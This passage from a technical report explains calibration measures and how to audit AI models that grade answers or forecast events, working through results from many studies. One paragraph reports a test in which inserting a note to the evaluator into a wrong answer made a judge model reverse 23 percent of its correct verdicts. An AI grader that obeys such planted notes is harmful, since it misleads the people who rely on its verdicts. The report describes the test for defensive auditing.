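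2. For each multiple *j*/*m*, compute the share of cases there, πⱼ, and the share of those with a yes outcome, ȳⱼ. The auditor can use the exact rounding probabilities as weights, so no simulation is necessary.
3. Compute

   SCDLₘ = largest value over *i* of Σ₍ⱼ≤ᵢ₎ πⱼ × max(ȳⱼ − (*i* + 1)/*m*, 0) + Σ₍ⱼ>ᵢ₎ πⱼ × max(*i*/*m* − ȳⱼ, 0)

4. Repeat with *m* = 2, 4, 8 and so on. For each *m*, take the larger of SCDLₘ and 1/*m*. The SCDL is the smallest of these numbers.

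The formula in step 3 describes a user whose threshold lies between *i*/*m* and (*i* + 1)/*m*. The first sum covers cases where the user does not act although the event is clearly frequent enough to justify acting, and the second covers cases where the user acts although the event is clearly too rare.

For Judge E, SCDLₘ is 0.035 with *m* = 8, 0.075 with *m* = 16 and 0.155 with *m* = 32, while 1/*m* is 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.031. The larger of the two values is lowest at *m* = 16, where it is 0.075, so the user should round to sixteenths by the same random method. That rounding turns 84 percent of Judge E's forecasts into exactly 1/2, and the umbrella carrier's regret falls from 1 to 0.16. The theorem guarantees every user a regret of at most 2 × SCDLₘ + 2/*m*, which here is 0.275.

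The gain in accuracy over binned ECE arises because errors are spread across bins, and noise in a bin changes a user's decision only if the bin is close to the user's threshold. Most of the noise in the other bins therefore does no harm. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that the expected sampling error is at most of order (log *N*)^1.5/√*N* for *N* labels, and slightly less for calibrated judges. No measure that protects all users in this way can have an error of smaller order than 1/√*N*. For example, in a sample of fair coin flips, heads or tails will usually be ahead by a share of that order, and a user who had bet on the other side would regret it. The theorem doesn't specify the constants, so an auditor can't use it to work out how many labels to collect.

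### Costs and experiments

Rounding discards information. Judge D also has its lowest value at *m* = 16, so its users should round to sixteenths too. After rounding, the umbrella carrier who was always right with the exact probabilities is right only 58 percent of the time. Swap regret after rounding does not count this loss, because it compares the user only with someone who sees the same rounded numbers. The guarantee also allows a loss of up to four times the SCDL, which is 0.20 when the SCDL is 0.05.

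Rossellini and colleagues tested the measures on simulated data in which the true probability mixes a straight line with a parabola. Their judge was a logistic regression fitted to 500 cases, so it became less accurate as the parabola's weight grew. Over 100 runs, ECE and the cutoff error rose with the extra cost to a user with a threshold of 0.35, while the distance to calibration was only weakly related to that cost.

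Bairaktari and colleagues repeated this set-up with SCDL, estimating each measure from 1,000 cases. The table gives the average estimate and its standard deviation for different weights on the parabola.

| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.8 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth calibration error | 0.021 ± 0.014 | 0.028 ± 0.013 | 0.027 ± 0.016 | 0.025 ± 0.016 |
| Cutoff calibration error | 0.030 ± 0.012 | 0.068 ± 0.016 | 0.110 ± 0.016 | 0.136 ± 0.015 |
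| Binned ECE, 10 bins | 0.043 ± 0.011 | 0.117 ± 0.015 | 0.140 ± 0.054 | 0.064 ± 0.065 |
| SCDL | 0.016 ± 0.003 | 0.036 ± 0.006 | 0.080 ± 0.014 | 0.076 ± 0.034 |

They conclude that SCDL can usually be estimated most reliably. But its values are also smaller, and at weights of 0.8 and 1 the cutoff error varies less than SCDL when each is measured relative to its own average. SCDL's very small spread at weight 0 probably also reflects its definition, since it often equals exactly 1/*m*, which is 0.016 when *m* is 64.

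In another test they reversed the judge so that it gave 1 − *p* instead of *p*. The cutoff error then had no correlation with swap regret, SCDL had a moderate correlation, and binned ECE had a high one. The users in this test acted on the exact probabilities, which makes it a stricter test of SCDL than its theorem requires. A reversed judge is also easy to spot on a reliability diagram, so the test matters mostly for automated audits in which nobody looks at one.

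### The main measures compared

Qiao and Zhao use a variant of the cutoff error that does better on truthfulness. It is the largest total error over all cases at or below some cutoff, and it is always between half the cutoff error and the full cutoff error. Discarding cases at random, as in the subsampled smooth calibration error, makes this variant truthful up to a constant factor when outcomes are independent. Their guarantee for decisions is weaker than one for swap regret, because it compares the user only with someone who always takes the same action.

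RankECE, which multiplies the errors of neighbouring cases, can be estimated without assumptions about the judge. Chatterjee and Barber prove that with 350 labels it is within about 0.16 of its expected value, in squared units, with 95 percent probability. It is also truthful on random samples, because no judge has a lower expected RankECE than a calibrated one. RankECE limits users' losses only if the judge's errors change gradually along the scale.

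The Brier score also gives an upper bound on CDL, because CDL is at most twice the square root of the score's miscalibration term, and that term never exceeds the score. For Judge A, this bound is 0.83, far above the actual CDL of 0.045.

In the table, "continuous" means that small changes in the probabilities cause small changes in the measure. "Estimable" means that the measure can be estimated without assumptions about the judge. "Truthful" assumes that the judge states all its probabilities before seeing any outcomes. "Sensitive to information" means that an informed calibrated judge scores better than one that always predicts the base rate.

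| Measure | Continuous | Estimable | Truthful | Useful for decisions | Sensitive to information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population ECE | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Binned ECE, fixed bins | No | Yes, but can miss errors | No | If users round to the bins | No |
| Brier score | Yes | Yes | Yes, strictly | Loosely | Yes |
| Smooth calibration error | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| SmoothECE | Yes | Yes, more slowly | No | If users add noise | No |
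| Averaged two-bin error | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Barely |
| RankECE | No | Yes | On random samples | If errors change gradually | No |
| CDL | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Cutoff calibration error | No | Yes | Roughly, in a subsampled version | Against monotone rules | No |
| SCDL | Yes | Yes | Not shown | If users round | No |

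## Auditing AI models that grade answers

Teams that grade answers with an AI model often use its confidence to decide which verdicts to accept and which to send to a person. They usually have to check the model's calibration themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Several independent studies have tested AI judges, but their headline figures are easy to misread because a judge's calibration error depends heavily on how hard the questions are and on what counts as a correct verdict.

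### Fourteen judges with nearly the same confidence

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers to hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. In each pair, one answer is right and the other contains a subtle error, and the judge has to pick the better one. The table gives the results when the models stated their confidence as a number from 0 to 100. This report adds the column of sums. TH-Score is a new measure from the paper. ECE and accuracy are in percentage points.

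| Judge | Accuracy | ECE | Sum | TH-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 77.4 | 11.8 | 89.2 | 17.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.9 | 12.1 | 88.9 | 14.6 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 74.3 | 16.0 | 90.3 | 12.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 65.7 | 27.3 | 93.0 | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3 | 18.0 | 82.3 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1 | 26.4 | 89.5 | 7.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 59.7 | 31.0 | 90.7 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.7 | 32.7 | 88.4 | 3.3 |
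| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 49.7 | 36.2 | 85.9 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7 | 39.3 | 89.0 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.0 | 47.4 | 89.4 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.4 | 30.5 | 69.9 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.9 | 57.0 | 83.9 | −0.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3 | 74.2 | 94.5 | −11.6 |

For 13 of the 14 judges, accuracy and ECE add up to between 82 and 95 percent. If a judge is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so the sum is its average confidence. Nearly all these judges had about the same average confidence, whether they got 20 or 77 percent of the pairs right. Their ECE therefore adds little information beyond their accuracy, and ranking them by ECE almost reproduces the ranking by accuracy (the rank correlation is 0.92). The fourteenth judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average confidence of at most 70 percent.

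Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 have almost the same accuracy and ECE, but DeepSeek-R1's Brier score is 0.13 and Qwen3's is 0.16, probably because DeepSeek-R1's confidence better separated right verdicts from wrong ones. Only these two judges did better than a constant forecast of their own accuracy. Even o3-mini, with an accuracy of 74 percent, scored 0.20, but it would have scored 0.19 by stating 74 percent confidence every time.

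### What counts as a correct verdict

Mistral-Nemo's accuracy of 20 percent is below the 50 percent expected from choosing between two answers at random, probably because of the scoring rule. Tian and colleagues do not state their rule, but they probably took it from the benchmark. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) shows each pair to the judge twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and gives no credit if the judge contradicts itself, so random guesses score about 25 percent. It also reports 50.86 percent for GPT-4o with a simple prompt, exactly the figure Tian and colleagues give for GPT-4o in their test of token probabilities, which suggests that both used the same rule.

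If this is the rule, some of the reported overconfidence arises because the judge states its confidence in a single verdict, while the score requires two correct verdicts. Suppose a judge is right 80 percent of the time in either order and states 80 percent confidence. If its two verdicts are independent, both are right in only 64 percent of pairs, so it would appear overconfident by 16 points. Real verdicts on the same pair are usually correlated, so the effect will often be smaller. But Mistral-Nemo's accuracy on single verdicts could easily be near 50 percent, in which case it would be overconfident by about 45 points instead of 74.

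### TH-Score

Tian and colleagues object that ECE ignores the confidence ranges that matter for decisions, such as the very confident verdicts a team would accept automatically. Their TH-Score looks only at verdicts with a confidence above 90 or below 10 percent:

TH-Score = (e^(*a* − 0.5) − 1) × *c*

where *a* is the accuracy of those verdicts and *c* is the percentage of all verdicts that fall in those ranges. (The published scores are about half what this formula gives, and two of the paper's tables attach some of the scores to different models.)

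TH-Score tracks accuracy even more closely than ECE does, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across the 14 judges. The formula also does not compare confidence with accuracy, so it can give a badly calibrated judge a better score than a perfectly calibrated one. For example, two judges could both be right 75 percent of the time. One always states 95 percent confidence, so it is overconfident by 20 points, and its TH-Score is 28. The other is perfectly calibrated, with 95 percent confidence in 30 percent of its verdicts and about 66 percent in the rest, and its TH-Score is 17. Correct verdicts with a confidence below 10 percent also raise the score, although a judge that is right at that confidence is badly underconfident.

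The result also depends on where the range starts, much as ECE depends on bins. GPT-4.1 scores slightly higher than R1-Distill-Llama with the usual cut-off of 90 percent. With a cut-off of 95 percent, R1-Distill-Llama scores 5.4 and GPT-4.1 only 0.4, because the range then contains just 1 percent of GPT-4.1's verdicts. A team that cares about confident verdicts would learn more from counting how many verdicts it would accept and how many of those are wrong.

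Tian and colleagues also built a "fuser", a model that reads the verdicts and explanations of several judges before giving its own verdict. With Qwen3 as the fuser, accuracy was 8.9 points higher and ECE 5.4 points lower than with Qwen3 alone. The rise in accuracy is large enough to explain the whole fall in ECE, which they present as better calibration.

### Why overconfident judges look calibrated on easy questions

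*Calibrating LLM Judges* compares three sources of confidence: the judge's stated confidence, agreement among ten repeated runs, and a probe. The probe is a linear regression that uses the judge's internal activations to predict whether the verdict is right. The researchers trained each probe on 4,000 labelled verdicts by minimising the Brier score. They then measured ECE and a version of the Kuiper statistic that gives confident verdicts more weight.

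The probes did very well on new verdicts from the same collection of questions. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge, the ECE on questions with objectively correct answers was 0.025 for the probe, compared with 0.131 for stated confidence and 0.208 for repeated runs. The table shows results on two other benchmarks for this judge and for J1 Llama 8B, a smaller model trained specifically for judging. Each cell gives the Kuiper statistic and then the ECE.

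| Judge and benchmark | Accuracy | Stated | Repeated runs | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, JudgeBench | 0.644 | 0.152 / 0.145 | 0.231 / 0.243 | 0.062 / 0.077 |
| Llama 70B, RewardBench | 0.890 | 0.035 / 0.045 | 0.039 / 0.052 | 0.065 / 0.067 |
| J1 Llama 8B, JudgeBench | 0.549 | 0.274 / 0.263 | 0.282 / 0.259 | 0.122 / 0.135 |
| J1 Llama 8B, RewardBench | 0.844 | 0.009 / 0.007 | 0.078 / 0.078 | 0.166 / 0.190 |

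The probes win on JudgeBench but lose on RewardBench, where easier questions can bring a judge's accuracy up to its stated confidence. For example, J1 Llama 8B's stated confidence has an ECE of 0.263 on JudgeBench and 0.007 on RewardBench. If the model was overconfident throughout on JudgeBench, its average confidence there was its accuracy plus its ECE, or 0.549 + 0.263 = 0.81, and on RewardBench it was about 0.84. Its confidence hardly changed, while its accuracy rose by almost 30 points and happened to match it.

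The paper describes the probes as conservative and argues that this is an advantage where mistakes have serious consequences. But the probes' probabilities may simply stay close to the judge's accuracy on the training questions. For J1 Llama 8B, that accuracy ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across subjects. By the same arithmetic, the probe's average probability for this judge was about 0.68 on JudgeBench and 0.65 on RewardBench, so it barely responded to difficulty either. The probe will look well calibrated on questions about as hard as its training questions and underconfident on easier ones.

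The probes also did little to separate right verdicts from wrong ones. For Llama 70B on JudgeBench, the probe roughly halved the ECE but raised AUROC only from 0.580 to 0.581. A fairer comparison would have recalibrated the stated confidence with the same 4,000 labels, which might have achieved much of the same improvement without access to the model's activations. The probes do need only about a tenth of the computing power that repeated runs require.

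### Newer judges

These studies mostly used models from 2024 and 2025. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested much stronger judges, along with Jev and 13 similar fast "decision models", which return probabilities without writing text. The accuracy in the table is for JudgeBench, averaged over both answer orders, so it is not comparable with Tian and colleagues' figures. The ECE pools several benchmarks, and the judges that reason before answering were tested on fewer of them.

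| Judge | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 0.947 | 0.087 |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 0.931 | 0.038 |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 0.844 | 0.075 |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.823 | 0.019 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.701 | 0.056 |

ECE no longer follows accuracy here. Opus 5.5 is the most accurate of these judges but has the highest ECE, 0.087. Only about 7 percent of its verdicts were wrong on the two main benchmarks it ran on, so overconfidence alone could hardly produce an ECE that high. It was probably underconfident in some of its verdicts. Jev's ECE of 0.019 is about what a perfectly calibrated judge would get by chance on 2,400 pairs with ten bins.

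Subramanian also tested whether a fast judge's confidence was useful by having it decide every pair and send its least confident verdicts to Opus 5.5. On LLMBar, an instruction-following benchmark, sending 17 percent of the pairs was enough to match Opus 5.5's accuracy of 91.7 percent. On JudgeBench, sending 60 percent gave 92.3 percent accuracy, still below the 94.4 percent for Opus 5.5 alone.

Good calibration on ordinary answers doesn't carry over to answers written to fool the judge. When Subramanian inserted a note to the evaluator in the wrong answer, Jev reversed 23 percent of its correct verdicts, compared with 0.4 percent for Opus 5.5. If a judge will grade text from people or models with a reason to cheat, the auditor needs to test it separately on answers written to fool it.

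### Moving a judge to another subject

A team may recalibrate a judge on mathematics answers and then use it for history. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) studied 1,176 such transfers across 13 judges and eight domains, including mathematics, programming, summarisation and general knowledge. Each judge stated the probability that an answer was correct. Afrin and Shihab use "accuracy" to mean the share of answers in a domain that are correct (the base rate), not how often the judge is right.

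In theory, the difference in base rate between two domains can't reliably predict how badly a recalibration map will transfer. Suppose a judge gives half of the answers 0.25 and the other half 0.75, and is calibrated in the original domain, so the map leaves its scores unchanged. In one new domain, the two groups are still correct 25 and 75 percent of the time. In another, these rates are reversed. The base rate is 0.5 in all three domains, so the difference is 0 in both transfers, but the ECE is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

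The difference correlated at 0.25 with the change in Brier score after recalibration, with a 95 percent interval from −0.09 to 0.55. With answers from another model, the correlation fell to 0.09. The judge's Brier score on 16 labelled answers from the new domain predicted this change better for both sets of answers.

Those 16 labels are even more useful for recalibrating the judge directly. The table shows the average change in Brier score for the eight main judges and how often recalibration made a judge worse.

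| Recalibration method | Change in Brier score | Made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, labels from one other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling, labels from one other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, labels from all other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling, 16 labels from the new domain | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling, 16 labels from the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |

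The judges started from a very poor average Brier score of 0.414, though, and the best method reduced it only to 0.243. Always answering 0.5 would score 0.25, so most of the gain came from making extreme probabilities less extreme. The recalibrated judges still carried little information.

These eight judges are small models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling with labels from another domain did harm in 55 percent of transfers. The only frontier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a Brier score of 0.232 before scaling. Platt scaling raised that score by 0.052 with another domain's labels and lowered it by 0.052 with 16 labels from the new domain. Labels from the right domain may matter more for stronger judges, but results from one model aren't enough to establish that.

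The 1,176 transfers also provide less evidence than they appear to. Each domain had only 40 questions, and each test used 24 answers, so individual results are mostly noise. The same answers appear in many transfers, and the main experiment has only 64 combinations of judge and domain.

Afrin and Shihab also derived a statistical test to reject transferred maps whose calibration error exceeds a chosen limit. The test almost never raised a false alarm, but it caught only 13 percent of the maps that exceeded the limit when it had 1,024 labels, and none when it had 16.

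With so few labels, the recalibration method has to be simple. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, found the same for panels of up to seven judges. Seven yes-or-no verdicts have 128 possible combinations, many of which will have no labels, so it is hard to estimate a separate probability for each. Simple methods, such as a weighted average followed by recalibration, had a lower squared error than this approach in 16 of 20 comparisons, although the difference was statistically clear in only 11.

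### Wrong reference labels

So far the labels have been treated as the truth, but answer keys and human markers make mistakes. Suppose a share *e* of the labels is flipped at random. Verdicts that are right with probability *p* will then appear right with probability

(1 − *e*)*p* + *e*(1 − *p*) = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*

If 10 percent of labels are flipped at random, answers that a perfectly calibrated judge scores at 0.95 will be labeled correct with an expected frequency of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.86. For answers scored at 0.7, the expected frequency is 0.66, and for those scored at 0.5 it remains 0.5. Random label errors therefore make a calibrated judge look overconfident, especially where it is most confident. An auditor who knows the flip rate *e* can remove this distortion by subtracting *e* from the observed frequency and dividing the result by 1 − 2*e*.

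This correction fails when the errors are mostly in one direction. *ARE-bench* (2026), a test of AI research agents, had two language models check the same 9,874 items on its marking lists. They agreed on 92.8 percent, but Qwen was more lenient in most of the disagreements. It passed 648 of the 1,764 items that DeepSeek failed, or 37 percent, and failed only 67 of the 8,110 that DeepSeek passed. If DeepSeek were always right and an auditor used Qwen's verdicts as labels, items with a 50 percent chance of passing would appear to pass 68 percent of the time. A judge that correctly gave those items a probability of 0.5 would then appear to underestimate their chance of passing.

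If the labels come from a model similar to the judge, the two may make the same mistakes, which the audit would then count as correct verdicts.

### Human preferences and the order of the answers

When a judge predicts which answer people prefer, there may be no single right label. If 70 percent of people would choose the first answer, a judge that predicts one person's vote should output 0.7. But some datasets record the majority vote of several people. With five voters, the first answer wins about 84 percent of the time, so a judge that outputs 0.7 will look underconfident. The auditor has to decide whether the judge is predicting one vote or a majority, and collect labels to match.

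Judges may also favour the answer they see first. An overall calibration score can hide this, just as it hid the difference between algebra and geometry answers in the earlier example. An auditor can detect it by checking calibration separately for verdicts that favour the first answer and verdicts that favour the second.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this idea to position, answer length and answers written by the judge's own model family. It recalibrates the judge using information about the text of both answers, and measures the worst Kuiper statistic in any group. Recalibration reduced this error by a median of 64 percent for position and 60 percent for length, compared with the raw confidence. The best of four existing methods, which include asking in both orders and averaging, reduced it by 36 and 22 percent. But the new method learns from human preferences, and it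 did best on the largest datasets, which contain tens of thousands of preferences. On RewardBench, which has about 3,000 pairs, two of the simpler methods handled position better.

The order of the answers affects some judges far more than others. Subramanian found that swapping the answers on JudgeBench changed 8 to 13 percent of verdicts from the strongest decision models, and 39 percent from Kev-4B, a small one. Verdicts also change when the same prompt is repeated. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 ten times on the same 80 prompts. One model gave the same verdict all ten times for 92.5 percent of the items, and the other for only 76 to 82 percent, depending on the order of the answers. The audit should therefore use the same number of runs as the team will, and average over both orders only if the team will.

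### An audit with 500 labels

Suppose a school wants to use Judge F, an AI model that marks short answers as right or wrong. Judge F and a teacher have both marked the same 500 answers, and *Y* = 1 means the judge's verdict agrees with the teacher's. Judge F uses only four confidence values. The last column shows the range in which the share correct would fall 95 percent of the time if the judge were calibrated.

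| Confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Share correct | Range if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 80 | 44 | 0.55 | 0.49 to 0.71 |
| 0.75 | 120 | 78 | 0.65 | 0.67 to 0.83 |
| 0.90 | 180 | 144 | 0.80 | 0.86 to 0.94 |
| 0.98 | 120 | 114 | 0.95 | 0.95 to 1.00 |

**Constant baseline and proper score.** Judge F is right in 380 of 500 cases, so a constant forecast of 0.76 has a Brier score of 0.182, compared with 0.170 for Judge F. The difference is 0.013, with a standard error of about 0.005, so Judge F's confidence carries some information. Murphy's decomposition gives a miscalibration term of 0.007 and a resolution of 0.019. Perfect recalibration would therefore lower the Brier score to about 0.163.

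**Reliability diagram.** The table shows everything the diagram would. All four points lie below the diagonal. The point at 0.90 is far outside its range and the point at 0.75 is just outside, so the judge is clearly overconfident in the middle of its scale. The share correct rises with confidence, so the CORP method would not merge any values.

**A continuous measure.** The smooth calibration error is 0.075. Because all the gaps have the same sign, this error and the ECE both equal the average confidence (0.835) minus the accuracy (0.76). A calibrated judge with these confidence values would have an error below 0.02 on average, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the error. If the 500 answers came from only 50 questions, the auditor would have to resample whole questions to check whether chance could explain it.

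**Results by subject.** The overall figure hides large differences.

| Subject | Verdicts | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 200 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Biology | 200 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| History | 100 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.24 |

If the judge were calibrated, the gap would have a standard error of about 0.025 in mathematics and biology and 0.035 in history. Judge F is well calibrated on average in mathematics, probably overconfident in biology, and badly overconfident in history. One recalibration map for all subjects would lower its confidence by about 0.075 on average, making it underconfident in mathematics and leaving it overconfident by about 0.16 in history. A separate temperature for history would work better. The school could fit one with 100 labels but would need other labels to test the result.

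If the school also wants the judge to pick the best of several answers to the same question, the auditor should check how well it ranks the answers to each question. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5.2's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the reference scores overall, but 0.70 among answers to the same prompt. Recalibration that kept the order of the scores brought them closer to the reference scores but did not improve the judge's choices.

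**Error at the acceptance threshold.** The school wants to accept confident verdicts without a teacher's check, as long as at most 10 percent of them are wrong. With a threshold of 0.90, it would accept 300 verdicts, 42 of them wrong (14 percent). With a threshold of 0.98, it would accept 120, 6 of them wrong (5 percent). *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson bound to allow for chance. The bound is the highest true error rate at which a sample would have this few mistakes at least 5 percent of the time. It is about 18 percent for the 0.90 threshold and 9.6 percent for 0.98, so only the stricter threshold meets the target.

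The way the school searches for a threshold also affects the bound. It can start with the most confident verdicts and lower the threshold step by step until the bound exceeds 10 percent. If it fixed the list of thresholds in advance, this search needs no correction, because it stops at the first failure. If it instead tries both thresholds and picks whichever looks better, it should use 2.5 percent for each instead of 5. The bound for 0.98 then rises to 10.6 percent, and neither threshold passes. In either case, the bound applies only to future answers with the same mix of subjects, so a larger share of history answers could push the error rate above the target.

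The result at 0.98 is based on six apparent mistakes, some of which may be the teacher's. If 2 percent of the teacher's marks are wrong at random, a judge that is right 98 percent of the time would appear to be right about 96 percent of the time, with about five apparent mistakes in 120. Before deciding, the school should ask another teacher to re-mark those six answers and a random sample of the 114 counted as correct, because rechecking only the six could make the judge look better but never worse.

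## Auditing forecasters

Calibration and proper scores mean the same thing here as before, but it is much harder to tell whether one forecaster is better than another. A school can collect 500 marked answers in a week, while someone auditing a forecaster has to wait for elections, court rulings and product launches, and often ends up with a few hundred outcomes, many of which depend on one another. Forecasters can also often choose which questions to answer.

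### Late outcomes and chosen questions

Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives a 20 percent chance to each of 100 events happening by 31 December. By the end of June, ten have happened and their questions have resolved as yes. None of the others can resolve as no until the deadline. An auditor who scored only the resolved questions in June would find that events given a 20 percent chance happened every time. To avoid this, the auditor can fix a set of questions in advance and score it only after every deadline has passed.

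ForecastBench (2025), a benchmark that compares AI systems with human forecasters, scored unresolved market questions against the crowd's forecast. This gives scores before the questions resolve, but it measures agreement with the crowd, so it penalises a forecaster who is right before the crowd is.

A forecaster's Brier score can depend more on the choice of questions than on skill. Suppose Forecaster G answers only questions with a true probability of 0.05 or 0.95, and Forecaster H answers only questions with a true probability of 0.3 or 0.7. Even if both always state the true probability, their expected Brier scores are 0.0475 and 0.21. *An IRT forecasting model* proposes estimating each forecaster's expertise and each event's difficulty together, as exam designers do with pupils and test items.

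Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for AI systems ("bots"), scores forecasters relative to one another on each question and ranks them by the sum of their scores. In its spring 2026 tournament, one bot's average score would have put it in the top five, but it finished 41st because it answered only 51 of the 297 questions. Ranking by the sum stops a bot from winning with a few lucky forecasts. But it also rewards answering more questions, so a high rank doesn't necessarily mean high accuracy per question.

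### Comparing two forecasters on the same questions

The safest comparison uses only questions that both forecasters answered at about the same time. For each question, the auditor computes the difference between their squared errors:

*d* = (*p*_G − *Y*)² − (*p*_H − *Y*)²

Let *d* be forecaster G's squared error on a question minus forecaster H's. If G gives an event a probability of 0.7, H gives it 0.6 and the event happens, *d* is 0.09 − 0.16 = −0.07, which favours G. The average of *d* over all questions is the difference between their Brier scores. Hard questions tend to raise both squared errors, so taking the difference cancels much of the luck.

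Suppose H is really better by 0.01, and *d* has a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions. With *n* independent questions, the standard error of the average is 0.1/√*n*. For an 80 percent chance of a significant result in a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. The auditor therefore needs

*n* = (2.8 × 0.1 / 0.01)² = 784 questions

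With 100 questions, the test would detect the difference only about 17 percent of the time.

A difference of 0.01 is small but not trivial. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts the gap between always answering 50 percent and the best human forecasts at 0.13 for Metaculus questions and 0.04 for sports, where 0.01 is a quarter of the gap.

### Related questions

The calculation assumes independent questions, but forecasting questions are often related. On Polymarket, a site where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, a single election can have dozens of markets. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,913 markets from only 1,916 events.

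Suppose questions come in groups of *m*, and the values of *d* within a group have a correlation of *ρ*. The variance of a group's average is then

(σ²/*m*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where σ is the standard deviation of *d*. With independent questions it would be σ²/*m*, so *n* related questions are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With groups of seven and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 2.8, so 784 questions are worth 280. The auditor would need about 2,200 to get back to the original power. If all the markets within an event had perfectly correlated differences, the 7,913 markets would be worth at most 1,916.

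Related questions can also make a calibrated forecaster look badly miscalibrated. Suppose the forecaster gives 0.8 to ten questions that all depend on the same vote, so that all ten resolve yes or all ten resolve no. The gap between probability and frequency is 0.2 if they resolve yes, which has probability 0.8, and 0.8 if they resolve no. The expected gap is 0.32, compared with about 0.10 for ten independent questions. As with several answers to the same question, the auditor can resample whole events. Two events with different names, such as inflation in two neighbouring countries, are harder to handle when they share a cause, because nothing in the data marks them as related.

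### Six models on Polymarket questions

The simplest test of whether a forecaster knows anything is to compare it with the base rate. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, September 2026) drew 3,000 yes-or-no questions from more than 600,000 resolved Polymarket markets and asked six language models for a probability on each, given only the question's text and no news or search. The table shows the results for about 1,500 questions that resolved on or after 30 June 2025. A constant forecast of the base rate scored 0.216 on them.

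| Model | Brier score | Improvement on the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | −0.018 |

All four Claude models beat the base rate by a modest but statistically clear margin. The larger Qwen model was indistinguishable from the base rate, and the smaller one was worse. Newer Claude models did no better than older ones. The study has no market prices or human forecasts for comparison, so it doesn't show how much better anyone could have done.

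Li and colleagues report Murphy's decomposition only for Opus. On these questions, its miscalibration term is 0.012, its resolution is 0.034, and the uncertainty is 0.215. Opus therefore lost to miscalibration about a third of what it gained by separating likely events from unlikely ones. Perfect recalibration would have lowered its Brier score from 0.193 to 0.181. Chance explains little of the miscalibration, since a calibrated forecaster would have a term of about 0.001 with ten bins and 1,500 independent questions. But most of the remaining score comes from low resolution, as Opus removed only 16 percent of the uncertainty.

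Resolution (0.048) and miscalibration (0.023) were both higher on questions that resolved before 2025, whose outcomes could have been in the model's training data. This would fit a model that partly memorized some outcomes and made overconfident forecasts on those questions. However, the margins of error overlap, and the two periods contain different questions.

Li and colleagues describe the later questions as "post-cutoff", meaning that they resolved after the models' training data ended. This is wrong for Sonnet 4.6, whose training data run to January 2026. By their counts, 488 of the model's 1,152 later questions resolved before then. Sonnet 4.6 may have seen some of those answers, although it scored no better than the other Claude models.

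They also conclude that the category of event matters far more than the model, because Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 0.126 on weather and 0.195 on sports. But those scores also depend on how uncertain the outcomes in each category are. If only 15 percent of weather markets resolved yes, a constant forecast of 15 percent would score 0.128 on them. A fair comparison needs to account for each category's base rate.

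In the paired comparisons, real forecasts were far from the textbook example. The published intervals imply that the standard deviation of *d* was between 0.13 and 0.21, so detecting a difference of 0.01 would take roughly 1,300 to 3,500 questions. Without pairing, it would take even more. For the two Opus models, the standard deviation would have been about 0.29 instead of 0.16, requiring more than three times as many questions for each model. Pairing helps so much because the models make similar mistakes. Across pairs of Claude models, the squared errors on the later questions had an average correlation of 0.75.

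Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.1 by 0.009, with a 95 percent interval from 0.001 to 0.017. This result is fragile because it is one of five comparisons and the interval treats the questions as independent. If related questions reduced the effective sample size by more than about a fifth, the interval would include 0.

### The market price as a baseline

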